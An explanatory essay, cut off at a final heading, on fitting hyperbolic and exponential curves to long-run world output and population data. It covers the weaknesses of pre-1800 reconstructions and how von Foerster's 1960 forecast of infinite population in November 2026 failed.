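# Forecasting accelerating growth from long-run economic and population data

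## What do exponential and hyperbolic growth mean?

Forecasters of long-run growth fit a curve to estimates of population or production over centuries or millennia, then extend it past the present. The usual measure of production is gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, while humanity's earliest doublings perhaps took millennia, according to Roodman's (2020) statistical study of output since 10,000 BCE, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Growth has therefore sped up in the past. Can forecasters use that record to predict whether it will speed up again, and when?

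Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time never changes, as with savings at fixed interest. Superexponential growth is any growth whose percentage rate rises over time. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth in which the percentage rate rises as a positive power of the current size. A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date, called the singularity date. An exponential curve also passes every limit eventually, but it remains finite at every date. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) quotes the economist Robert Solow, who thought that claiming a quantity "will exceed any stated bound before Christmas" was quite different from claiming that it will do so eventually.

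### The growth equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, applied a hyperbolic equation to world population and forecast infinity for 13 November 2026. In Roodman's notation the equation is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the population or economy, t is time, and dy/dt is the amount it gains per year. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, s·y^B. The constant s scales this rate, and the scale exponent B determines how strongly it depends on size. At B = 0 the growth rate doesn't depend on size, so growth is exponential. With B between 0 and 1 the growth rate rises with size, but less than proportionally. At B = 0.5, for example, an economy has to quadruple for its growth rate to double. At B = 1 the growth rate is proportional to size, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate.

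To solve the equation for B above 0, collect the y terms on one side and integrate. The result is that y^(−B) falls in a straight line as time passes. Call the date at which it hits zero T. Then y^(−B) = sB(T−t), which rearranges to

y = (sB(T−t))^(−1/B)

As t approaches T, the bracket goes to zero and y goes to infinity. Substituting the solution into s·y^B gives a growth rate at time t of 1/(B(T−t)), which depends only on B and the time left until T.

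If B = 1 and 100 years remain before y becomes infinite, y initially grows at 1% a year. Each doubling of y halves the time left, so the next three doublings take 50, 25 and 12.5 years. In an exponential economy growing at 1% a year, every doubling takes about 69 years. At B = 0.55, Roodman's estimate for GWP, each doubling takes about 32% of the time left. All three cases in the table start from 1% growth.

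| B | Years until infinity | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential) | never | 69 years | 69 years | 69 years |
| 0.55 | 182 | 58 years | 39 years | 27 years |
| 1 | 100 | 50 years | 25 years | 12.5 years |

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* arrives at similar numbers from a different set of output estimates: an economy growing at 1% a year would be about 200 years from infinity, which corresponds to a B of 0.5. Von Foerster and colleagues had already pointed out that the doubling time shrinks in line with the time left. (They printed the ratio as 0.445. Their own formula gives about 0.50.)

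Writers use "hyperbolic" in different senses, which has caused some confusion. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) reserves the word for B = 1, where the graph is a true hyperbola. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (Korotayev and Malkov, 2012) calls that case "simple hyperbolic" and uses "quadratic-hyperbolic" for B = 0.5. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) defines the hypothesis it tests as a growth rate proportional to size, which is also B = 1. Roodman's comment on Garfinkel's post objects that evidence against B = 1 may not count against B = 0.5, and a curve with B = 0.5 still reaches infinity in finite time. The wider sense, which covers any B above 0, is more useful for forecasting.

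Growth can accelerate forever without reaching a singularity, staying finite at every date. In a model by the demographer Ronald Lee, which Roodman reviews, population and technology can follow double exponentials, curves whose logarithm grows exponentially. Their growth rate rises with the logarithm of size rather than a power of it, so in the simplest case the growth rate doubles only when size is squared. A double exponential can be hard to distinguish from a hyperbola over a limited stretch of noisy data.

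### Why the hyperbola looks straight

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman plots one GWP series in three ways. On ordinary axes it lies flat for millennia and then shoots up. The second graph spaces $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion equally on the vertical axis. Exponential growth would form a straight line on that scale, but GWP bends well away from one. The third graph also spaces 1,000, 100 and 10 years before 2047 (the median explosion date in his model) equally on the horizontal axis, and the points lie close to a straight line.

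The reason is in the solution above. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y = −(1/B)·log(T−t) + constant

which is the equation of a line with slope −1/B. Every tenfold cut in the time left multiplies y by the same factor, 10 if B = 1 and about 66 if B = 0.55.

The graph is persuasive but needs to be read with care. With T at 2047, the two centuries from 1820 to 2019 take up about a third of the horizontal axis, more than the ten thousand years before 1 CE. This is partly why revolutions in farming and industry look like small ripples. The forecaster also has to choose T before drawing the graph. Von Foerster and colleagues state that the points fall on a straight line only with an appropriate value for the end date. Yakovenko considers the plot a poor tool for finding that date, and cites an earlier analysis of population in which the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette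 tried 2030, 2040 and 2050. The exponent B fell as the date got later, from about 1.14 to 0.99 to 0.88.

Yakovenko plots 1 divided by population against ordinary time. If B = 1, this gives a straight line that falls towards zero and meets the time axis at the singularity date, T. This method doesn't require guessing T in advance, but it does assume a value for B.

### Population, output and output per person

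Forecasters use data on world population, gross world product (GWP), and GWP per person. In the data that Yakovenko uses, world population rose from about 4.5 million in 10,000 BCE to 8.06 billion in 2023. In Roodman's series, GWP rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The starting figure is 4 million people times $400 each, an estimate of bare subsistence. GWP per person is GWP divided by population, so the growth rate of GWP is roughly the sum of the other two growth rates. If population grows by 1% a year and GWP per person by 2%, GWP grows by about 3%.

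Before 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so early GWP growth was mostly population growth. The GWP and population series therefore contain much the same information for that period and are not independent evidence for a forecast.

They have since diverged. The demographic transition is the shift from high to low death and birth rates. Death rates fall first, so population grows fast until birth rates fall too, as Our World in Data's *Demographic transition* explains. World population growth peaked at over 2% a year in 1963 and was below 1% by 2020, according to *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026). The United Nations (2024) expects world population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. If GWP is to accelerate from here, nearly all of the acceleration will have to come from output per person.

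### Fitting the past and predicting new data

Extending a 12,000-year curve is a version of what psychologists call the outside view, a forecast based on the statistics of past cases. An inside view is based on the details of the case at hand. *Timid choices and bold forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) traces over-optimistic plans to the inside view. LessWrong's *Inside Outside View* describes an experiment in which Japanese students expected, on average, to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. They said they had finished earlier essays one day before the deadline too.

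For the world economy, Roodman sets out a reasonable inside view: population growth is fading, countries that are catching up will slow down once they have caught up, and total growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less. Taking the outside view means setting these details aside and looking at how growth has changed with the size of the economy in the past. This is an odd outside view because the world economy has only one history, so its earlier periods have to serve as the similar cases, whereas the students had a record of similar essays. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected to using the outside view this way because this year's Christmas shopping resembles last year's far more than the invention of the internet resembles the invention of agriculture. In a comment, Roodman concedes part of the point and warns against taking the inside–outside distinction too seriously, since rival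 curves can each pass for the outside view.

A forecaster first chooses a type of equation, such as linear, exponential, hyperbolic or S-shaped, and then uses the data to estimate parameters such as s and B. Korotayev and Malkov fitted two hyperbolic curves to world output from 1 to 1973 CE. The curve with B = 1 accounted for 99.56% of the variation and reached infinity in 1987. The curve with B = 0.5 accounted for 99.86% and reached infinity in July 2005. Korotayev and Malkov offer the 2005 date as a joke and hold that the hyperbolic pattern ended in the 1970s. Because output in 1973 was so much larger than any ancient figure, a curve can account for nearly all the variation by matching only the last few points.

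A close fit can also mislead through overfitting, which means matching chance variation in past data so closely that the curve predicts new data badly. The risk grows with the number of adjustable parameters. A simple hyperbola has few, so the greater danger is that growth never followed a hyperbola or no longer does.

Roodman adds in a comment that "fit" means little until one specifies what kind of error is allowed. If a model is a curve plus an unrestricted error term, every curve fits, even the Manhattan skyline, because the error absorbs whatever the curve misses. The standard remedy is to assume that errors are independent and average zero, and then check whether they are. For example, an S-shaped curve that went flat in 1950 would fall short of actual population in every later year, and that unbroken run of errors would count against it.

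A more direct check is an out-of-sample test, which compares a curve with data that played no part in fitting it. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of a textbook by the statisticians Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, says that a forecast's accuracy can only be determined this way. In practice, researchers fit the curve to the earlier part of a series and test it on the rest. *Forecasting and Model Evaluation* repeats the statistician Chris Chatfield's warning about the common cheat of trying several models on the withheld data and keeping the best one. This is hard to avoid with world history, because anyone who chose a hyperbola in 2020 already knew about the industrial revolution, even if they left its figures out of the fit. A clean test has to use data from the years after publication, and there are not many of those yet.

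### Three claims

Writers on long-run growth often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that growth accelerated, that it will accelerate again, and that one can forecast the date.

Both sides of the debate agree that growth accelerated at some point. Garfinkel, who is sceptical of the hyperbolic interpretation, says we can be confident that the growth rate rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. The two sides disagree about whether that rise continued a much older trend, and Garfinkel finds almost no evidence that it did. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes the past data as a reasonable but ambiguous fit to steady acceleration.

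Predicting that growth will accelerate again requires reasons, beyond a good fit to past data, to think that whatever drove the earlier rise is still at work or could resume. AI Impacts considers the record consistent with very large increases in growth, but notes that growth has fallen well behind the long-run trend over the last half-century. It leaves open whether the long-run trend or the recent one deserves more weight. The prediction also doesn't depend on growth being hyperbolic. The economist Robin Hanson describes past growth as a few separate jumps and expects another one.

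Predicting the date of the singularity requires much more. By the formula above, the time left equals 1 divided by B times the current growth rate. For an economy growing at 3% a year, that is 33 years if B = 1, 61 years if B = 0.55, and 333 years if B = 0.1, though growth is accelerating in all three cases. The calculation also assumes that today's growth rate lies on the curve. Since output cannot be infinite, it is also unclear what event the date would mark. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years, and interpret it as an abrupt change to a new regime. They count the peak in population growth around 1970 as part of that change, although it came about 80 years before the central date.

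## How much is known about output and population before 1800?

Almost none of the data from before 1800 comes from direct counts. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, dates the first modern censuses to the late eighteenth century and their spread to the nineteenth. Earlier world population totals are reconstructions, and most of them derive from the work of a few authors who borrowed from one another.

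### Population

The oldest figures in common use come from a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey. He put the human population at 125,000 in 1 million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. He multiplied an assumed population density by an assumed inhabited area. For 300,000 BCE, he used 0.012 people per square kilometre and 85 million square kilometres.

Later population estimates are not clearly better than Deevey's. Robin Hanson dismissed Deevey's numbers as "forty year old speculations" and preferred, among others, a 1984 estimate of half a million people between 1 million and 500,000 BCE. Roodman found that the density and area behind that estimate actually multiply to 9.65 million. He kept Deevey's figures, which the economist Michael Kremer had used in an influential 1993 paper on population growth, because he saw no obvious improvement.

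For population from 10,000 BCE onward, Kremer and Roodman both rely on the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote popular historical atlases. The book gives populations for the territories of modern countries, usually at intervals of a century or half-century. McEvedy and Jones wrote of their numbers, "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." They gave figures for the Maghreb before the nineteenth century, although they said there was nothing on which to base a calculation. Their series for Burma begins in 400 BCE, but the evidence they cited was a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871.

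Guinnane, an economic historian at Yale, worked out how they filled such gaps. Sometimes they worked backwards from the first census. Often they seem to have picked a round growth rate and calculated the population from it. They also copied growth rates between places they considered similar, so Afghanistan has exactly half of Iran's population in every year before 1900, and Kenya and Uganda have identical populations until 1800. For 35% of countries, they assumed the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. Elsewhere they estimated how many people an economy of a given kind could have fed.

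Later datasets drew on these numbers. The economist Angus Maddison used them extensively for the years before 1500. HYDE, the History Database of the Global Environment, is a Dutch project that maps past land use for climate modellers. In *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (2017), Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues took HYDE's population figures before 1950 largely from McEvedy and Jones, Maddison, and the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci. Our World in Data's *Population* (2024), probably the series most readers see first, takes its continental values before 1800 directly from HYDE.

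Agreement between these series is weak evidence that any of them is right. Roodman reports that published world totals for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, and describes a consensus that formed as authors copied, adjusted and extended earlier figures. McEvedy and Jones said their totals match earlier ones largely by construction. Specialists who work from local evidence disagree much more. *Economists vs Historians on Economic History*, a post on the ancient history blog Book and Sword, reports that estimates differ threefold for the Roman Empire under Augustus, where some census figures survive, and twentyfold for the Americas in 1492.

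Klein Goldewijk and colleagues attach uncertainty bands to HYDE's estimates:

| Year | World population | Band | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4.4 million | ±100% | under 10,000 to 8.9 million |
| 1 CE | 232 million | ±75% | 58 to 406 million |
| 1700 | 592 million | ±25% | 444 to 740 million |
| 1900 | 1.64 billion | ±5% | 1.56 to 1.73 billion |
| 2000 | 6.11 billion | ±1% | 6.05 to 6.17 billion |

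For 10,000 BCE, the HYDE team's text gives 95%, but their printed range amounts to 100%, which is also the figure Roodman uses. The bands are deliberately wide and have no stated probability. They rest partly on the spread of published estimates and partly on the team's own judgement. Published estimates for 1 CE run from 170 to 330 million, well inside HYDE's range, although the copying described above would narrow that spread regardless of the true population.

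### Output

A GWP figure for an early period is a population estimate multiplied by a guess at income per person. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a review of the available datasets, finds that only two attempts at a long-run world series come close to best practice, Maddison's and the economist Bradford De Long's.

Maddison's *The World Economy* (2001) gives world aggregates for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820, with more frequent estimates after that. Some of the early growth is assumed. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, describes Maddison's preferred approach for 1500 to 1820, which assumes that income per person stays constant in Asia and Africa, grows by 0.1% a year in Latin America and Eastern Europe, and grows by 0.2% a year in Western Europe.

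Maddison's series has no figures before 1 CE and none between its benchmark years. Roodman uses the $400 subsistence figure for 10,000 BCE and every earlier date. Between known points, he assumes that the logarithm of income rose linearly with the logarithm of population. Kremer puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 50 million in 1000 BCE and 170 million in 1 CE. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of that growth had happened by 1000 BCE, so income must also be two-thirds of the way from $400 to Maddison's $467 for 1 CE. That gives $444 per person and a world output of $22 billion. Over the whole ten thousand years, income rises by 17% while population rises more than fortyfold, so an error in the population figures causes an error of almost the same percentage in GWP.

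De Long used a different method to estimate income per person back to 1 million BCE. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world population grew faster when income per person was higher, with each extra percentage point of growth corresponding to $1,165 of extra income. De Long assumed that this relationship held throughout history and used it to infer income from population growth. For 1 CE, Kremer's series implies population growth of about 0.055% a year, averaged over three neighbouring intervals. Multiplying this by $1,165 gives $64, and adding the roughly $340 that De Long's table shows when population is barely growing gives an income of $404 per person.

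The two methods disagree about the first millennium:

| Income per person (1990 dollars) | 1 CE | 1000 CE | 1500 CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Long | $404 | $494 | $512 |
| Maddison | $467 | $453 | $566 |

De Long estimates that income rose by 22% between 1 and 1000 CE and by only 4% over the next five centuries, while Maddison estimates that it fell by 3% and then rose by 25%. De Long's early rise comes entirely from estimates of population, which Kremer took from McEvedy and Jones. In Kremer's series, population grows more than twice as fast around 1000 CE as around 1 CE, and De Long's formula converts that difference into higher income.

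The choice of income estimates also affects how fast total output grows. With De Long's incomes, GWP grows by about 0.065% a year in the first millennium and 0.10% a year from 1000 to 1500. With Maddison's incomes and the same population figures, it grows by 0.04% and then 0.14%. The growth rate therefore rises by a factor of about 1.6 with De Long's incomes and more than 3 with Maddison's.

Roodman prefers Maddison's figures. He doubts that a nineteenth-century relationship applies to earlier economies, because by that century income and population were escaping the Malthusian pattern, in which extra output supports more people until income per person falls back to subsistence. De Long also offers a second version of the series, which he prefers. It adds an extra fourfold rise in income since 1800 to reflect goods that did not exist before then. This cuts income in 1 CE to $109 per person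 and world output that year from $69 billion to $18.5 billion. Roodman leaves this adjustment out because the variety and quality of goods also improved between 800 and 1800, by an amount nobody has measured.

The evidence that early incomes were low is better than the evidence that they rose or fell. De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (Equitable Growth, 2014 reprint with new material) says "we can make data up out of thin air" by inferring poverty from slow population growth. Well-fed preindustrial populations with plenty of land could double every generation, as European settlers in the Americas did. World population grew by only about 0.07% a year between 5000 BCE and 1345, so food must have been scarce. Skeletons support this inference. Adult men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches tall, against 69 inches today, and their heights show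 no consistent trend between the invention of farming and the industrial age. This is good evidence that average income was near subsistence, but it can't determine whether the world average in the year 1000 was $453 or $494.

### Testing a curve on data made with a curve

Some of these numbers rest on an assumption about how growth behaves. McEvedy and Jones defended their total for 1 CE because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone agreed described population growth. Guinnane infers that they believed population grew at a constant rate until the late Middle Ages. If so, anyone who uses their figures to test whether early growth was constant will get a result that partly reflects that belief. The demographer Jean-Noël Biraben complained in 1979 that most authors dealt with gaps in the ancient record by assuming more or less regular exponential growth.

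This circularity makes the data much less useful for deciding between constant and accelerating growth, but it does not automatically favour a hyperbola. Assuming constant growth would tend to hide any real acceleration before 1500, and assuming acceleration would make it appear in the data even if it never happened.

Estimates of output have a similar problem. De Long calculated early incomes from population growth, so they can't serve as evidence that the two moved together. Roodman's interpolation makes income rise and fall with population, so world income per person in his series falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, as population falls, although historians think that average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death because the survivors had more land each. He acknowledges that the method may understate such short-term effects.

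Judgements about the economy also influenced the population figures. Maddison chose McEvedy and Jones's numbers for Africa over earlier alternatives because they had "assumed a more dynamic growth process". Guinnane points out that neither source offers independent evidence about the African economy. A researcher who uses these figures as a proxy for African economic growth learns mainly what McEvedy and Jones believed about that growth.

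Interpolation also makes historical data look more certain than they are. Suppose an author has estimates for 1 CE and 1000 CE and fills in a value for every century between them. If a regression treats all eleven values as separate observations, growth will look very regular and the margin of error will be small, even though only two of the values contain any information. Roodman suspects that HYDE's evenly spaced series was interpolated in this way, so he doesn't use its population figures. He does use its uncertainty bands, giving the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones.

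Guinnane mainly criticises research that compares countries, and some of his criticisms matter less for world totals because unrelated errors in the country estimates partly cancel in the sum. But errors do not cancel if researchers gave neighbouring countries the same guessed growth rate or adjusted the world total to fit a curve.

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* reaches a similar conclusion about the world series and calls most premodern growth data "extremely unreliable". Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE, which span most of the time since farming began, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

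### Radiocarbon dates and recent revisions

Archaeological data provide a way to estimate past populations without relying on McEvedy and Jones. Researchers collect radiocarbon dates for charcoal, seeds and bones from a region and count how many fall in each period. More dated remains suggest more people. Garfinkel looked at several recent archaeological datasets that he believes economists had not analysed, and concluded that the best-grounded data are at least weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth.

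A commenter on his post accepts that the radiocarbon series often show isolated bursts of rapid growth between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE. Population might have doubled about every 2,000 years on average, in which case a doubling time of 500 to 2,000 years between 1 and 1500 CE need not be an acceleration. But the commenter distrusts the method where people were changing how they lived and what they made. A community that takes up farming may leave more datable material per person, and the count of dates would then rise faster than the population. The bursts also come at different times in different places, and the commenter found that simulated growth with a smooth underlying trend and random shocks often looks like two exponentials joined together. The dispute over whether growth came in jumps depends partly on this point. Neither side claims that radiocarbon dates give a reliable estimate of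 total world population.

The newest version of HYDE uses radiocarbon evidence more narrowly, to help establish when and where farming began. Klein Goldewijk (2025), in *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2025)*, lists new radiocarbon data for Eurasia and archaeologists' assessments for other regions. Copernicus Land Change Lab's *HYDE project* lists only one population revision for this version, covering Africa between 1850 and 1950. The standard output series has changed little for the distant past. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run* (updated July 2026) still draws on Maddison's 2010 database alongside the 2023 version maintained by his successors.

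### What the errors can and cannot hide

Errors like these are too small to obscure the overall acceleration. AI Impacts considers a constant growth rate a poor model of De Long's series because its growth rates span five orders of magnitude. De Long's table gives a slightly smaller spread. Output grows by about 0.0003% a year between 1 million and 300,000 BCE and by 5% a year between 1960 and 1965, roughly 17,000 times as fast. Even with a tenfold error in the earliest populations, the later rate would still be thousands of times the earlier one. AI Impacts also says its conclusions do not seem to depend on the disputed figures from before 10,000 BCE.

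Population growth accelerated after 1700 even if HYDE's uncertainty bands are used to make the acceleration as small as possible. With the highest population for 1700 and the lowest for 1900, growth between those dates averaged 0.37% a year. Starting with only 10,000 people in 10,000 BCE and ending with the same high figure for 1700 makes earlier growth as fast as possible, but it still averaged just under 0.1% a year, about a quarter of the later rate.

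The evidence for accelerating growth is much more fragile before 1500. The reply to Garfinkel notes that the apparent speed-up after 1 CE would disappear if the population estimate for that year were off by a factor of 1.5. The table below shows the effect of changing only that estimate, while keeping Kremer's figures of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 425 million in 1500 and 1,625 million in 1900.

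| Population in 1 CE | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 1 to 1500 CE | 1500 to 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 0.061% | 0.34% |
| 255 million (1.5 times as many) | 0.042% | 0.034% | 0.34% |
| 330 million (highest published estimate cited for HYDE) | 0.044% | 0.017% | 0.34% |

With Kremer's figure of 170 million people in 1 CE, growth speeds up after that date. With either of the other estimates, it slows down, and both are well within HYDE's range. The scale exponent B, calculated from the first two periods alone, is about 0.2 with Kremer's figure and slightly below zero with 255 million.

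There is disagreement about how much this weakens the case for a long accelerating trend. Garfinkel thinks that a rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution, with no dependable data before it, fits a one-off transition at least as well as a hyperbola. The commenter agrees that dropping the figures for 1 to 1500 removes some support for continuous acceleration, but argues that it also removes some evidence against it. On a hyperbolic view, the five centuries since 1500 count for about as much as the period from 10,000 BCE to 1500, and growth clearly accelerated in those five centuries, where the data are better. Better ancient population figures, particularly for 1 CE, could help settle the matter, but the sources needed to produce them mostly do not exist.

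## What became of the 1960 forecast of infinite population in November 2026?

Von Foerster and colleagues fitted their hyperbola to population reconstructions of this kind and published it in *Science* on 4 November 1960. Few forecasts from long-run data have been tested for so long, as there are now 66 years of new figures and the predicted date has passed. The curve was still within about 6% of the actual population in 1990, but in autumn 2026 the world had about 8.3 billion people rather than an infinite number (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

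### A coalition against nature

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. He and his co-authors, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, started from a population's growth rate, its birth rate minus its death rate. With unlimited food and no hazards, that rate stays constant and the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume the rate falls as numbers rise, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier for predators to find. If the rate falls in a straight line as the population grows, the population follows the logistic curve, an S-shape that levels off at a ceiling. Logistic curves fit the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

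The authors thought humans might differ from other animals because they communicate. Animals that can't communicate well are like players in a game where one player's gain is nearly always another's loss. People can form coalitions, an idea the authors borrowed from game theory, and in the extreme case the whole species acts as a single player against nature. A larger coalition may be better at removing hazards and raising living standards, so the growth rate could rise with population.

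Their evidence for this was brief: the long build-up of human society, the growth of cities, and the recent spread of mass communication. They didn't measure any of these. Instead they assumed that the growth rate was proportional to some power of population and checked whether the resulting curve fitted the historical totals. (The economist Michael Kremer later gave a related argument, in which more people come up with more ideas.)

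### Fitting the curve

A search of the literature produced 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The authors dropped figures that they suspected of being copies of one another. They then used least squares, which chooses the parameters that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is world population and t is the date in years. The scale exponent B is 1 divided by 0.99, or about 1.01, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population. The authors gave the singularity date a margin of ±5.5 years and the power of 0.99 a margin of ±0.009. The typical (root mean square) gap between an estimate and the curve was about 7%.

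The formula describes the last few centuries much better than the first millennium, where its fit has not held up. For 1700 it gives 580 million people, very close to HYDE's 592 million. For 1 CE it gives 95 million, whereas the published estimates cited for HYDE run from 170 to 330 million. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* still calls the close fit over two thousand years a "striking discovery".

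The choice of day was partly a joke. In Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that a margin of five and a half years is too wide to predict a particular day. Even without the margin, a date given to a hundredth of a year covers almost four days, including the 13th.

Von Foerster and colleagues also ran the formula backwards for fun. It implied a population of about 200,000 a million years ago and a first, solitary human about 200 billion years ago, far earlier than any estimate of the age of the universe. They accepted that the formula is meaningless where people could not communicate.

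The curve also had to fail before it reached infinity in November 2026. Its growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it passes 50% a year in late 2024. Even if nobody died and every girl and woman, infants included, had a baby every year, the population would grow by only about 50% a year. It was an open question how long before November 2026 births would fall short of the curve.

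### Could Charlemagne have predicted the date?

Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that, given their equation and the population evidence of the time, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If this were right, the curve would have passed something like an out-of-sample test three times over a thousand years. The authors called the calculations simple but did not print them.

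If B = 1, two population estimates are enough to roughly reconstruct the singularity date. The time left after the second estimate is the interval between the two estimates divided by r − 1, where r is the ratio of the later population to the earlier one. For example, a population that doubles in a century would become infinite after another century.

If population followed the curve, and Charlemagne in 800 had population estimates for 1 CE and his own time, each with a typical error of 7%, his forecast date for infinite population would typically be off by about 310 years. The same method gives errors of about 55 years for Elizabeth in 1600 and 25 years for Napoleon in 1800. These errors, except perhaps Elizabeth's, are close enough to the published numbers to suggest that the authors did something similar. If so, they calculated how much errors in the data would shift the date if the curve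 were correct, which doesn't test whether it is correct.

Applying the two-estimate rule to modern reconstructions is a better check:

| Estimates | Population | Implied singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer, 1 CE and 1500 | 170 and 425 million | about 2500 |
| HYDE, 1 CE and 1700 | 232 and 592 million | about 2800 |
| Kremer, 1500 and 1900 | 425 and 1,625 million | about 2040 |
| HYDE, 1700 and 1900 | 592 and 1,640 million | about 2010 |

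With the first pair of estimates, Elizabeth would have been wrong by more than 450 years. The date is close to 2026 only for pairs that include the nineteenth century, when population growth had already sped up. The dates from the early pairs are also extremely sensitive to the population figure for 1 CE. Replacing HYDE's 232 million with the curve's 95 million moves the date in the second row from about 2800 to about 2025.

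None of the three rulers had this kind of evidence anyway. Scholars reconstructed these totals long afterwards, when they already knew how fast population had grown since.

### Predicted and actual population

The next table compares the formula's values for the start of each year with United Nations estimates for the middle of the year. The last two columns show average annual growth since the previous row.

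| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Actual compared with formula | Growth on the curve | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% higher | | |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 13% higher | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% higher | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 10% lower | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 36% lower | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 70% lower | 9.3% | 1.2% |

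Population stayed above the forecast curve for more than three decades, until the curve overtook it in the mid-1990s. Commentators usually date the forecast's failure to about then. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, considers the formula right until the 1990s, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it began to lose accuracy around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still above the curve in 1994, halfway to the date.

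The break appears about twenty years earlier in the growth rates than in the totals. From 1960 to 1975 population grew faster than the formula required. From 1975 to 1990 it grew more slowly, and its lead over the forecast began to shrink. Someone who compared only the totals would have seen a successful forecast throughout the 1980s, although the growth rate was falling when the formula required it to rise.

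The gap then widened quickly. For November 2025, a year before the forecast date, the formula gives 179 billion people. For the day before that date, it gives about 62 trillion, or roughly 24 square feet of land per person.

The formula's growth rate depends on population. At 8.3 billion people it requires growth of more than 4% a year, whatever the singularity date. Deseret News (2026) puts the actual rate at 0.9%, so moving the date later would not make the formula fit.

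### The critics and the word "forecast"

*Science* printed a set of letters about the paper in March 1961 and one from Ansley Coale, a Princeton demographer, in June. The authors answered both times, and their reply to Coale was several times as long as his letter. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern (2026) calls the replies spirited. Von Foerster's papers show that he wrote a withering answer to one letter, then learned that the letter's author was joking and had to revise his answer just before publication.

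The two sides disagreed about method. Demographers normally project population from birth and death rates, whereas von Foerster and his colleagues extrapolated the total directly. The cyberneticist Stuart Umpleby took the physicists' side and in 1990 published an article called "The Scientific Revolution in Demography". He lists it with several other contributions to the dispute in *Papers on World Population*.

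Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published a reply in April 1962 titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". In demography, a projection usually means a calculation of what would happen under stated assumptions. A forecast also asserts that those assumptions will hold, or are likely to. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz made a projection in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050* (1977) when he calculated that 4 billion people, increasing at the then-current rate, would become about 15 billion by 2050. The United Nations now expects a peak of around 10.3 billion. That doesn't make Keyfitz's arithmetic wrong, because he did not predict that the rate would stay the same.

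The 1960 paper contains both a projection and a prediction. Its subtitle makes infinite population conditional on growth continuing "as it has grown in the last two millenia", and this projection remains true. But in the text, the authors wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years". They argued that this was a modest step because it extended a record of nearly 2,000 years by only about 70 years, or 4%.

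Calendar years are a poor measure of the step from 1958 to the singularity in 2026. The 1960 paper's graph used a logarithmic scale for the time left. That scale has no zero, so the distance to the singularity is infinite on it, as is the growth that the curve requires over that distance.

Later contributors asked whether population was keeping up with the curve. In July 1975 the mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science* "Is Doomsday on Target?", when population was about 13% above the curve. Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in the same journal in September 1987. The title was accurate, but the lead had shrunk to about 8% in twelve years. The growth rate was supposed to keep rising, so the shrinking lead was a sign that the trend had already broken.

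### Why growth slowed

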